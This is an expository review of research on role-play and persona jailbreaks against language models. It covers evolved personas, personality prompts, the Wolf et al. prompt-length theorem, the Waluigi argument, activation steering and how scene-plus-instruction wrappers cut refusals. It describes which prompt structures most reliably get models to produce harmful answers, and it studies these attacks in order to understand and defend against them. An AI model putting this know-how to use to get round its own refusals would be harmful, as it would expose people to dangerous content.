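(Some rows add up to more than 100% because different judges scored refusals and harm, and because a reply can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content.)

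On AdvBench, the models almost never refused and almost never gave a harmful answer. They changed the subject or gave a harmless reply. The usual apologetic refusal seems to be part of the Assistant's style, and a model playing another character may drop it without becoming more likely to help.

The selection rule partly explains this result. Zhang and colleagues kept the personas that produced the fewest refusals, and a persona that makes the model evade every request without refusing scores very well by that measure. When they selected for harmful answers on GPT-4o mini instead, the best persona raised the harmful share on TrustLLM from 22.5% to 45.1%. It also cut refusals from 84.8% to 23.7%, a smaller drop than with the persona selected for few refusals. So a general-purpose persona can make harmful answers more common by itself, if it is selected for that effect.

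The refusal-ending personas were more useful when added to other attacks. PAP, a method that rewrites a harmful request to make it look innocent, succeeded 54.6% of the time on GPT-4o with AdvBench requests, and 71.2% of the time with the persona added. Most other combinations also improved, but on TrustLLM, adding the persona to the GPTFuzzer attack on GPT-4o slightly lowered its success rate, from 43.1% to 40.7%. The persona that Zhang and colleagues had selected for harmful answers did not help PAP, which succeeded 43.7% of the time with it and 44.1% without it. They suspect that a persona selected to produce harm by itself becomes too specialized to combine with other attacks.

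The personas carried over to other models unevenly. The one evolved on GPT-4o mini cut GPT-4o's refusals on AdvBench from 99.2% to 1.5%, but the open model Llama 3.1 8B still refused 87.5% of the time. With the persona evolved on GPT-4o, a short system instruction not to easily adopt bad personas brought that model's refusals back up to 48.5%. On GPT-4o mini, the same instruction raised refusals only from 1.3% to 5.0%.

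Experiments on a model's internal activity also suggest that the persona and the refusal are partly separate. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes attempts to stop role-play attacks by adjusting this activity. Suppressing the activity associated with the persona left 79.5% of the attacks working, amplifying the activity associated with refusal left 38.0%, and doing both left 17.5%.

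### Ordinary roles

The personas in these experiments came from people or programs trying to jailbreak a model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, asked whether a harmless role can also affect a jailbreak. They call the condition a model is in because of earlier context its operational state. They set this state with a system prompt and left the attack unchanged.

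Five of the system prompts each described a person high in one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. Park and colleagues tested these prompts on seven small open models with 50 AdvBench requests and three existing attacks. The attacks were PAIR; AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks written by people; and LAA, which adds a string of text tuned with the model's token probabilities. Park and colleagues prepared every attack against the model with no personality assigned.

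No personality produced a harmful answer without an attack, but at least one personality raised the attack's success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. In the most striking case, the success rate of the LAA attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% in the default state to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person.

The count of 18 makes the effect look more consistent than it was, because it compares the best of five personalities with a single default. In nine of the 18 combinations, the best personality succeeded on only one or two more requests than the default, and each request counts for two percentage points. In seven, it raised the success rate by ten points or more. At least one personality lowered the success rate in 12 of the 21 combinations.

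No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious prompt raised LAA's success on Llama 2 7B by 56 points, but made no difference to AutoDAN on the same model or to LAA on the larger Llama 2 13B. Agreeableness cut AutoDAN's success on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%, but raised LAA's on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 10%. Park and colleagues conclude that a persona's effect depends on how it combines with the attack and the model.

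They found the same thing with 15 roles that users had shared online, such as tutor, editor and engineer. On Llama 2 13B, LAA succeeded 14% of the time by default. With the roles, its success rate ranged from 4% for an engineer who optimizes code to 64% for a philosophy tutor. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 roles raised the rate from its default of 2%, but the roles ranked very differently by effect. A data analyst raised the rate to 74% on the 7B model but lowered it slightly, to 12%, on the 13B model.

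This is hard to explain as the return of a harmful character, because nothing about a data analyst is harmful. Park and colleagues suggest that post-training may not carry over equally well to every state. If a model learned to refuse mostly as the default Assistant, it might refuse less reliably in any other role, however respectable. They also found that a measure of Llama 2 13B's internal activity, taken just before it replied, predicted which attacks would succeed. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the average success rate in each state, though they don't claim that it shows what caused the difference.

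The persona still matters when the model and the attack are fixed. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them with LAA on Llama 2 13B. The five personalities kept the same order, from openness at 46.8% on average down to agreeableness at 18.4%. Wording mattered too, as all five averages were 6 to 17 points higher than the results for the original prompts. The original agreeable prompt had made the model safer than its default of 14%, but its paraphrases made it less safe on average.

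The largest shift in the study was quite specific to the test. On two other sets of harmful requests, LAA failed every time on Llama 2 7B, whatever the personality. The 58% also came from a setting where the model always chose its most probable next token. When Park and colleagues allowed more randomness, the differences between personalities narrowed. At the most random setting they mention, the default success rate rose from 2% to 20%.

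All seven models were small, and the biggest changes occurred in Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Personas may affect more capable models less. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability, and recorded how often the models wrongly refused harmless tasks. The persona affected refusals less in more capable models. The researchers think earlier research overestimated the effect of personas and that the choice of model and task explains much of that effect.

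## How long a prompt has to be

If a prompt works as evidence about who is speaking, we should be able to calculate how long it must be to bring out a harmful character. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) did this for a simplified language model in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They proved that if training leaves a badly behaved character with any probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out, and they gave a formula for a sufficient length. The result applies only to characters that training has made less likely but not removed, since no prompt can raise a probability of zero.

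### How each sentence changes the odds

Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of two components, each of which assigns a probability to every possible text. P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. Before anyone enters a prompt, the model's overall distribution P is

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where α is the weight of the bad component. It is as if the software picked a component at random, choosing the bad one with probability α, and then used it to write the whole text. Someone who saw only the text would have to work out which component had written it.

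Bayes' rule gives the answer. After a prompt *s*, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

odds after *s* = α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)

A prompt that is 1,000 times as probable under the bad component as under the good one multiplies the odds in favor of the bad component by 1,000. The model's next sentence comes from the two components in proportion to the new odds. Each further sentence multiplies the odds again, so the logarithms of these factors add up.

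β measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. Suppose the bad component writes a text one sentence at a time. For each sentence, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the bad component and its probability under the good one. β is a lower limit on the average of that logarithm at every point in the text. A typical sentence therefore multiplies the odds by at least about e^β.

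γ describes how bad the bad component is. Wolf and colleagues assume a scale that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. γ is a negative number, and the bad component's average score has to stay at or below it whatever text comes first. This condition excludes a villain who reforms after a kind word.

According to their Theorem 1, a prompt of

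(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. The proof is short. If the bad component writes many prompts of *n* sentences, the logarithm of the ratio averages more than β*n*, so at least one of those prompts must exceed β*n*. After that prompt, the model's average score differs from the bad component's by at most 2e^(−β*n*)/α. Making this smaller than ε and solving for *n* gives the formula, with a little room to spare.

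### A worked example

Suppose that log 1/α is 24, β is 8 and ε is 0.1. Wolf and colleagues consider values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β possible for Llama models. The bad component then starts with a weight of about 1 in 26 billion. The three logarithms in the formula are 24, 2.3 and 1.4, and dividing their sum by 8 gives about 3.5 sentences, or four in practice.

If each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly e^8, or about 3,000, they change like this:

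| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its share of the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 26 billion | almost 0% |
| 1 | 1 to 8.9 million | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 1 to 3,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | even | 50% |
| 4 | 3,000 to 1 | 99.97% |

Nearly all of the visible change happens as the prompt grows from two sentences to four. A tester who stopped at two would see about one bad reply in 3,000 and could easily conclude that the model was safe.

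Now suppose the developer trains the model further and this squares α, making the character another 26 billion times rarer. Log 1/α doubles to 48, and the formula gives about 6.5 sentences, so an attacker needs only three more than before. If the same training also doubles β to 16, the total falls to about 3.2 sentences, slightly fewer than before the extra training.

Prompt length therefore depends on both how rare a character is and how strongly each sentence points to it. A character can become far rarer without needing a longer prompt, as long as each sentence becomes stronger evidence for it. If a new model needs longer prompts than an old one, its bad character may be rarer, or it may just be harder to tell apart from the good one. To infer α from prompt length, we would need to know β.

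### Defenses that add sentences

Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to three common defenses. One is an aligning prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation that encourages good behavior. If the instruction is typical of the good component, it shifts the odds toward that component, and the attacker has to shift them back. The sufficient length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction. With one set of their estimates from Llama 2, about 1.5 extra sentences for each sentence of the instruction is enough, plus a smaller allowance for chance. A ten-sentence instruction would add about 20 sentences to the sufficient length for the guarantee to hold nine times out of ten.

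The model's own replies can also increase the amount of text a user needs. If a user opens by demanding a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal stays in the context as evidence for the good component. The user then has to supply more bad text than if everything had gone into a single prompt. This is a reason to put an entire scene into the first message.

A developer can also generate *n* replies and show the user only the best one. This adds (log *n*)/β sentences to the sufficient prompt length. With β at 8, picking the best of 1,000 replies takes 1,000 times as much computation but adds less than one sentence.

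Theorem 1 guarantees only that at least one suitable prompt exists, and an attacker might never find it. A further theorem covers prompts sampled at random from the bad component. Its guarantee requires prompts at least twice as long as Theorem 1 does, and longer still if the evidence varies a lot from sentence to sentence. In the worked example, with this variation estimated from Llama 2, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of random prompts work once they are 32 sentences long.

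### Three sentences on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built substitutes. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model trained with RLHF, one on statements expressing disagreeableness and the other on statements expressing hostility to immigration. Each copy then generated ten prompts of at least ten sentences each.

Wolf and colleagues gave these prompts to the original chat model one sentence at a time and collected 32 replies after each sentence. They labeled the replies by hand, judging only the first sentence of each. After one sentence of disagreeable text, all the replies were still good. With more sentences, bad replies appeared and became common. They also measured how far the chat model's predictions were from those of the fine-tuned copy. The gap shrank in a roughly straight line over the first three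 sentences. From the line's slope and starting point, they estimated that log(1/α)/β was about 3, which is the number of sentences at which the theory puts the odds at even. The replies turned bad at a similar length. Adding the model's default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The pretrained version of the same model produced bad replies after only one sentence, and the change was more gradual. Wolf and colleagues estimated its β at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's.

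These results depended on how the text was formatted. A few sentences of bad text were enough to make the chat model misbehave when markers for the start and end of a user's turn separated the statements, so that the text looked like a conversation. In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues put the bad statements on separate lines without those markers. The chat model stayed well behaved, and they used it as the good component in that experiment.

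The mixture model can explain this result. Bad text is evidence against the good component only if that component was unlikely to produce or encounter it. An Assistant that has learned to expect unpleasant text from users may treat a page of it as ordinary input, while a conversation full of such statements may be much harder to reconcile with a well-behaved speaker. But this explanation came after the result, and the formula can't be used to predict which format will work.

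Some of the fivefold difference in β may come from formatting. Wolf and colleagues used turn markers for the chat model but plain line breaks for the pretrained one, because the markers mean nothing to a model that hasn't had chat training.

### Rarer but easier to single out

Wolf and colleagues conjecture from the difference in β that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer (lower α) but also easier to single out (higher β). This is plausible because a pretrained model imitates all kinds of people, including decent people who sometimes say hateful things, so one hateful sentence is weak evidence about the speaker. A trained Assistant almost never writes such a sentence, so the same words are much stronger evidence that someone else is speaking. If β rose fivefold, log 1/α could also rise about fivefold without making the sufficient prompt any longer.

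Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and their tests of two traits on one pair of models are thin evidence for it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) provide an independent check in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They modeled how a model's behavior changes as a prompt includes more examples of that behavior. Their formula has one term for the behavior's starting probability and others for how much the model learns from each example. They fitted it to the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts with many examples of harmful behavior. Post-training had lowered the starting probability of that behavior but had not made the behavior harder to learn from examples.

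This supports the part of the conjecture about α. It also counts against the hope that post-training makes each example weaker evidence, but it doesn't establish the part about β, which is that examples become stronger evidence.

Arora and colleagues also ran a controlled version with small models that they trained from scratch on artificial sequences, drawn equally from five random processes. They then fine-tuned each model on sequences from just one process and checked whether examples in the prompt could bring back the other four. Light fine-tuning changed the starting probabilities a lot but left the model's knowledge of the other processes mostly intact. Heavier fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift their starting probabilities toward the favored process. So in these small models, a little fine-tuning only made a behavior less likely,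 while more of it began to remove the behavior.

### The Waluigi argument

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, had already argued that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Suppose a prompt describes a chatbot named Bob who hates croissants. Bob may sincerely hate them, or he may secretly love them and live in a country that bans them. Both characters fit everything Bob has said so far, so the model has to give each some probability.

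Nardo gives three reasons to expect the opposite character. On the internet, rules often appear near people breaking them, so a forum's ban on a topic suggests that its users discuss it. Stories tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse traits. And a trait takes a lot of information to specify, but once a model has it, reversing it takes very little more. By this reasoning, once OpenAI has trained an assistant with rules, a prompt needs to add little to describe one without them. The DAN prompts fit this reasoning, since they asked for ChatGPT without its restrictions.

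Nardo measures a character's rarity as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is Wolf and colleagues' log 1/α in different units. He claims that this number is much smaller for the bad character once the good one is in place. Both expect training to make bad behavior more accessible in some way, but for different reasons. Nardo expects the bad character to become more probable, while Wolf and colleagues expect it to become less probable but to need less evidence relative to its rarity.

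The measurements on Llama models fit Nardo's version poorly. The pretrained Llama 2 turned bad sooner than the chat model, and post-training lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior in Llama 3.1. But *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to Nardo, argues that the effect shouldn't appear for simple traits already common in the training data. A model can write an unkind character without first learning to be a kind one. Disagreeableness and hostility to immigration are both common on the internet, so the experiments with those traits don't rule out the effect for a more unusual character, such as an AI that rejects its developer's rules.

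According to the reply, many traits also have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. The reply also distinguishes the probability of the opposite character from its skill at behaving badly, since a training method might increase the first without increasing the second.

Nardo also conjectured that a long conversation would tend to end with the bad character in control. Good behavior is weak evidence against a bad character, which can behave well for a while to hide its nature. A good character has no reason to behave badly, so one bad line should rule it out permanently.

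Commenters found a gap in this argument. Suppose the good character always writes the letter A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the good character and makes a B less likely, so the chance that a B ever appears is only 50%. The argument works better if the model has a limited context. With a context of ten letters, the bad character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. If the bad character also keeps writing B once it has started, the model will eventually get stuck writing B. Nardo accepted that the change was not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

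### From the theorem to real prompts

Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that a language model learns from many sources of text, some showing worse behavior than others. We can always group these sources into two sets and treat each as a component. But their result also requires that the components stay distinguishable over a long text and that the bad one stay bad whatever text precedes it. Grouping the training data guarantees neither condition. The justification also fits pretraining better than RLHF, which rewards replies instead of training the model to predict text from those sources.

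*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains when a mixture of this kind is exact. If someone generates training data by drawing a hidden task at random and then producing a sequence from it, the best possible predictor of that data is a mixture over tasks, weighted by Bayes' rule. A real network trained on the data only approximates that predictor. The approximation has worked well in synthetic settings, such as simple regression problems, but a commercial chatbot is much further from the ideal case.

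As evidence that the mixture is relevant to real models, Wolf and colleagues show that a simple classifier can separate good statements from bad ones using Llama's internal activity. Its accuracy averaged about 95% over 100 behaviors for the 7-billion-parameter model, which shows that the model represents the difference. But a model that recognized bad text and refused to continue it would probably pass the same test, and adding more bad text to its prompt might make it more likely to refuse.

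The fine-tuned stand-ins raise a similar problem, because the copy that wrote the prompts was a new model and the original may not have contained a matching component. Wolf and colleagues reply that the copy should resemble a component of the original if the original had trained on similar statements. The chat model's predictions moved toward the copy's as the prompt grew, which is some evidence for their view. But a model that continues whatever style it is given would show the same movement.

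The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt that works. A single phrase that is far more typical of the bad component than of the good one can have the same effect as several ordinary sentences. A one-line jailbreak is therefore consistent with the theorem, and so is a long one, because its writer may have missed something shorter. Contradicting the formula would require proof that no prompt of the stated length works, and nobody can test every prompt.

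The proof differs from real jailbreaks most in the kind of text it uses. Its prompts are samples of the bad character's own writing, while a role-play prompt usually consists of instructions about whom to play. Bayes' rule applies to both, since it depends only on how much more probable the text is under the bad component. But β describes only the character's own sentences, so it can't be used to work out how far a sentence of instructions shifts the model toward the character. The DAN-era prompts averaged roughly 400 words, far more than the three or four sentences in the worked example. Some instructions may even make the character less probable. By November 2023, GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside some well-known jailbreak texts, so those texts had become evidence for a refusal.

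An attacker who prompts with samples of a character's writing also has to supply those samples. An attacker can easily write a few hostile sentences about immigrants to get more of the same, but someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can't supply a page of them first. Examples from other subjects might help. A role-play prompt avoids this problem by describing an expert who knows the answer.

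The theorem also assumes that each new sentence adds at least β to the evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that it still holds if the evidence per sentence declines as the text grows, provided it doesn't decline too fast. If it declines in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sentences, the worked example needs about 12 sentences instead of 3.5, and squaring α raises that to about 42 instead of 6.5. Making a character rarer would then protect the model much better than the original formula implies.

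### Predicting the turning point

Researchers can measure the size of that decline. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how many examples it takes to bring out a character, and whether a formula could predict the number. They used five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each one, they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a particular statement. Half called for a "yes" from the character and half for a "no", so a model couldn't match the character by always answering "yes".

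Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the answers the character would give, laid out as a conversation between a user and the model, and ended with a new question. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability that the model, usually Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, would answer the new question as the character would. They averaged this probability over 100 random sets of examples for each prompt length.

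The probability followed an S-shaped curve. It changed little over the first few examples, rose quickly around a turning point and then leveled off near 100%. The probabilities in the worked example's table follow a similar curve. Both curves have this shape because evidence raises the logarithm of the odds steadily, but the probability hardly moves until the odds are close to even.

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity when it gave the character's answer and its activity when it gave the opposite answer. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activity at one layer of the network while the model was answering. This technique, activation steering, can push a model toward or away from a character without changing the prompt.

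Their theory treats steering as a shift in the prior, the character's probability before the model has seen any examples. The examples then supply the evidence. The two effects add together in the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of the character = *b* + *gN*^(1−*d*) + *km*

*N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of the steering. The constants to be fitted are *b*, the starting log odds; *g*, the force of the examples; *d*, how quickly additional examples lose force; and *k*, the effect of one unit of steering. The turning point is the number of examples at which the log odds reach zero. With made-up values of −6 for *b*, 2 for *g* and 0.5 for *d*, the turning point without steering is nine examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to four, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 16.

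The experiments matched this pattern. Steering toward the character shifted the whole curve toward fewer examples, and steering away shifted it toward more. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each character and model, leaving out some steering strengths each time, and then predicted the results at the strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five characters. The correlation between predicted and actual turning points was 0.97 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

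These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the formula had already been fitted to the same character in the same model at other steering strengths, so the predictions only filled gaps in a known pattern. Predicting the turning point for a new character or an untested model would be much harder. The correlation can also be high even when the predictions are consistently somewhat too high or too low.

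A good fit also doesn't show that the model contains separate characters. In Arora and colleagues' tests on artificial data, several formulas with no characters in them described the curves about as well as the Bayesian one. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an average error of about 4.9% against 6.2% for the next best. The steering results are harder to explain without something like a prior, because a single added term accounted for the shift at every prompt length.

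Steering stopped working this way when Bigelow and colleagues made it too strong. The answers then drifted toward chance, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that Phi-4-mini might represent the characters differently, or that their method for finding the steering direction had failed.

Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the main model, took on the characters after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The larger model may have given these characters a higher starting probability, or it may have learned more from each example. The number of examples alone doesn't show which, just as prompt length doesn't show whether α or β changed.

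These results all concern yes-or-no answers. A model that agrees with a psychopath's statements has adopted part of the character, but it hasn't helped anyone do harm. The formula also describes averages, and Bigelow and colleagues found that it fits them better than it fits the raw data. It can estimate how many typical examples it takes to call up a character, but a carefully chosen prompt may need far fewer.

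## Role-play prompts taken apart

Most role-play prompts combine several kinds of text, such as a role, a scene and rules for the answer, which Wolf and colleagues' theorem treats as a single piece of evidence about who is speaking. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) separated these parts to find out which of them get a model to answer a harmful request.

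### Eight versions of each prompt

They wrote four wrappers, which present the request as part of academic threat analysis, military intelligence work, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack to find weaknesses) or the study of a historical case. All four settings are professional, whereas the "do anything now" prompts cast the model as a lawless chatbot. Each wrapper opens with a persona text that gives the model a role and an assignment. A scene then introduces the request, which appears in quotation marks. Instructions after the request set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

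The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard collection. For each request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With the wrappers, they refused between 0% and 10.4% on average. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, refused no requests in any wrapper. The historical wrapper was the least effective on the other three models, which refused 12.7% to 21.0% of the requests inside it.

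Part of this drop may have come from the system prompt, because only the plain requests included one telling the model to be a helpful assistant. But Gemma doesn't accept system prompts, so only the wrapper changed in its case, and its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. The refusal counts were also unreliable. When Chowdhury and colleagues scored new replies by their meaning, Gemma refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests, so the original count probably missed nearly half of its refusals.

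The main experiment treated the standing instruction the same way throughout. Chowdhury and colleagues included or left out each of the three parts, which gave eight versions of every prompt, and tried them on 257 AdvBench requests and 200 from HarmBench. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over the four wrappers:

| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other replies |
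|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scene | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scene | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scene and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

### What each part added

No single part had much effect on its own. The persona text alone raised the share of harmful answers by only 3.7 percentage points. Combinations were far more effective. Across all four models and without a persona, adding the scene to the instructions raised the share by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scene raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to the combined scene and instructions raised it by only 12.4 points.

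That last figure understates the persona's contribution, because the other two parts had already produced most of the gain. In the three-model averages, the persona added 31.2 points to a prompt with only a scene and 24.5 to a prompt with only instructions. Averaged over all six orders in which the three parts can be added, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points gained, the scene for 24 and the instructions for 27.

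This pattern resembles the S-shaped curves that Bigelow and colleagues found when they added examples of a character's answers to a prompt. If the log odds of a harmful answer start at −5 and each part of the wrapper adds 3, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.7% with no parts, 12% with one, 73% with two and 98% with all three. The second part raises the chance most, even though each part adds the same amount of evidence. But any process with a threshold would produce a similar curve, so the pattern doesn't show that the model is inferring who is speaking.

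The judge is a larger source of uncertainty than the sample size. It marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, including 8,001 it had counted as harmful answers. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the effects if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favorable way. Adding the scene to the instructions would still have an effect of at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scene at least 17.9. But the effect of adding the persona last could be anything from −26.5 to +46.3. These are extreme cases, and nobody has measured how often the labels were wrong.

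### Whether a character does the work

The results count against the idea that naming a role is what unlocks harmful answers. *RoleCDE* (2026) similarly reports that in dilemmas where a role's values conflict with ordinary morality, models tended to make the conventionally moral choice even when the prompt explicitly assigned them the role. This fits the finding by Yi and colleagues that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters.

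A role can even make a model safer. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), roles such as mother or judge helped cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe replies on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also used role-playing critics to refine the replies, so the assigned role may explain only part of the drop.

But a prompt can suggest a character without naming one. In the persona selection model, all of the text is evidence about the speaker. A request quoted in a military briefing, followed by rules that call for a full answer, suggests a speaker who would give one. The scene and the instructions may together have brought out a character. Or they may have made the request look like legitimate work, with no change of character. The experiment separates pieces of text, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

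Chowdhury and colleagues put harmless AdvBench requests inside the scene and instructions of the military and red-team wrappers. The judge marked between 32% and 43% of the replies as harmful, depending on the model. The wrappers may have brought out a harmful character, which might volunteer harmful material that nobody had requested. Or the judge may have wrongly marked replies as harmful because of their grim professional tone, in which case the rates for harmful requests are probably too high as well. The persona text lowered the share of replies marked harmful to between 22% and 33% in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, so if there was a harmful character, the assigned role was apparently not its source.

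The instructions also seem to have determined what a model did once it stopped refusing. Refusal rates were almost the same with the persona and scene (23.6%) as with the scene and instructions (23.7%), but the first pair produced harmful answers 50.5% of the time and the second 65.8%. Zhang and colleagues' evolved personas had shown a more extreme form of the same gap.

### From the request to the answer

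Chowdhury and colleagues also examined what a successful wrapper changes inside a model. Each layer of the network represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called its state. The researchers averaged these states over the words of the harmful requests, did the same for the harmless counterparts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, which they call the harmful–benign contrast, should mostly reflect harm because each pair of requests matched in topic and form.

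They calculated the contrast for plain requests and again for the same requests inside a wrapper. They then scored how much of the plain contrast survived:

score = ⟨wrapped contrast, plain contrast⟩ / (length of plain contrast)²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

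They measured this score at the request itself and at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the last tokens before the model's response. The figures below are averages over the last quarter of the layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 is left out because it had no surviving refusals to compare.

| Requests refused without a wrapper | At the request, wrapper ended the refusal | Where the answer begins, wrapper ended the refusal | Where the answer begins, refusal survived |
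|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests while reading them. Most of that difference had disappeared by the start of the answer, and the loss was greater when the wrapper worked. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. It also appeared in Gemma, where the standing instruction had not changed.

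Some of the pattern would occur in any model that processes text from left to right. Instructions placed after a request can't affect how such a model represents the request, while the states where the answer begins can reflect the whole prompt. On AdvBench, the score at those states was only 0.26 to 0.30 even when the model still refused, so most of the weakening happened whether or not the attack succeeded. The further drop to 0.09–0.14 was associated with success.

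The wrappers often left very few refusals. The academic wrapper left four on AdvBench in Llama and none in Gemma or Qwen2.5. But the gap remained when Chowdhury and colleagues used only wrappers that left at least 20 refusals.

### Editing where the answer begins

To test whether these states affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the prompt the same and added back the part of the contrast that the wrapper had removed. With the best settings, Llama again refused every request that a wrapper had made it stop refusing. Qwen2.5 went back to refusing 71.1% of such AdvBench requests in the academic wrapper, but Qwen3 gained only 0.2 points in the military one. Removing the contrast from the states for plain prompts made models stop refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had refused. These results are optimistic because the team calculated and tested the edits on the same requests.

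A second kind of edit, tested on new requests, undid the average effect of one part of the wrapper. When the prompt had no persona, undoing the scene's effect cut harmful answers by 13.2 points in Qwen3, by 71.7 in Gemma, and by amounts in between in the other two models. But it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In those two models, the edit made refusal more likely in general and did little to restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

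The edit usually had less effect when the prompt included the persona text. Undoing the scene's effect cut Llama's harmful answers by 14.1 points with the persona present, compared with 54.5 without it. The persona may have made the model comply in another way that the edit didn't block, which would help explain why the persona still mattered in the full wrapper despite having the least effect by itself.

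Chowdhury and colleagues avoided most of the side effects with a narrower edit on Llama. In one layer, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens, with those from the same request without the scene. Harmful answers in the red-team wrapper fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. To use this as a defense, a developer would first have to find and remove the scene in each prompt.

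It is unclear what these heads respond to. In a small sample, Llama refused every request when the scene called for instructions for carrying out the activity, but gave harmful answers to 53% to 81% of requests when the scene called for an analysis. Transferring the heads' outputs from the instruction prompts to the analysis prompts cut the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points. But transfers between different wordings of the analysis scene also changed the rate, by as much as 25 points, so the heads don't simply distinguish instructions from analysis.

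The study covers two English-language collections, four wrappers and mostly small models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the red-team wrapper raised harmful answers on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%, but the model still refused 64.8% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version in the same wrapper. The internal pattern was similar in the larger model, though Chowdhury and colleagues did not check whether the same heads mattered.

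### Recognizing harm without refusing

Researchers had already found that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses. A direction is a pattern of change across the numbers that make up this activity, and researchers can add or remove it.

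Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing how harmful the model represents the instruction to be. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, as a LessWrong summary of the paper notes.

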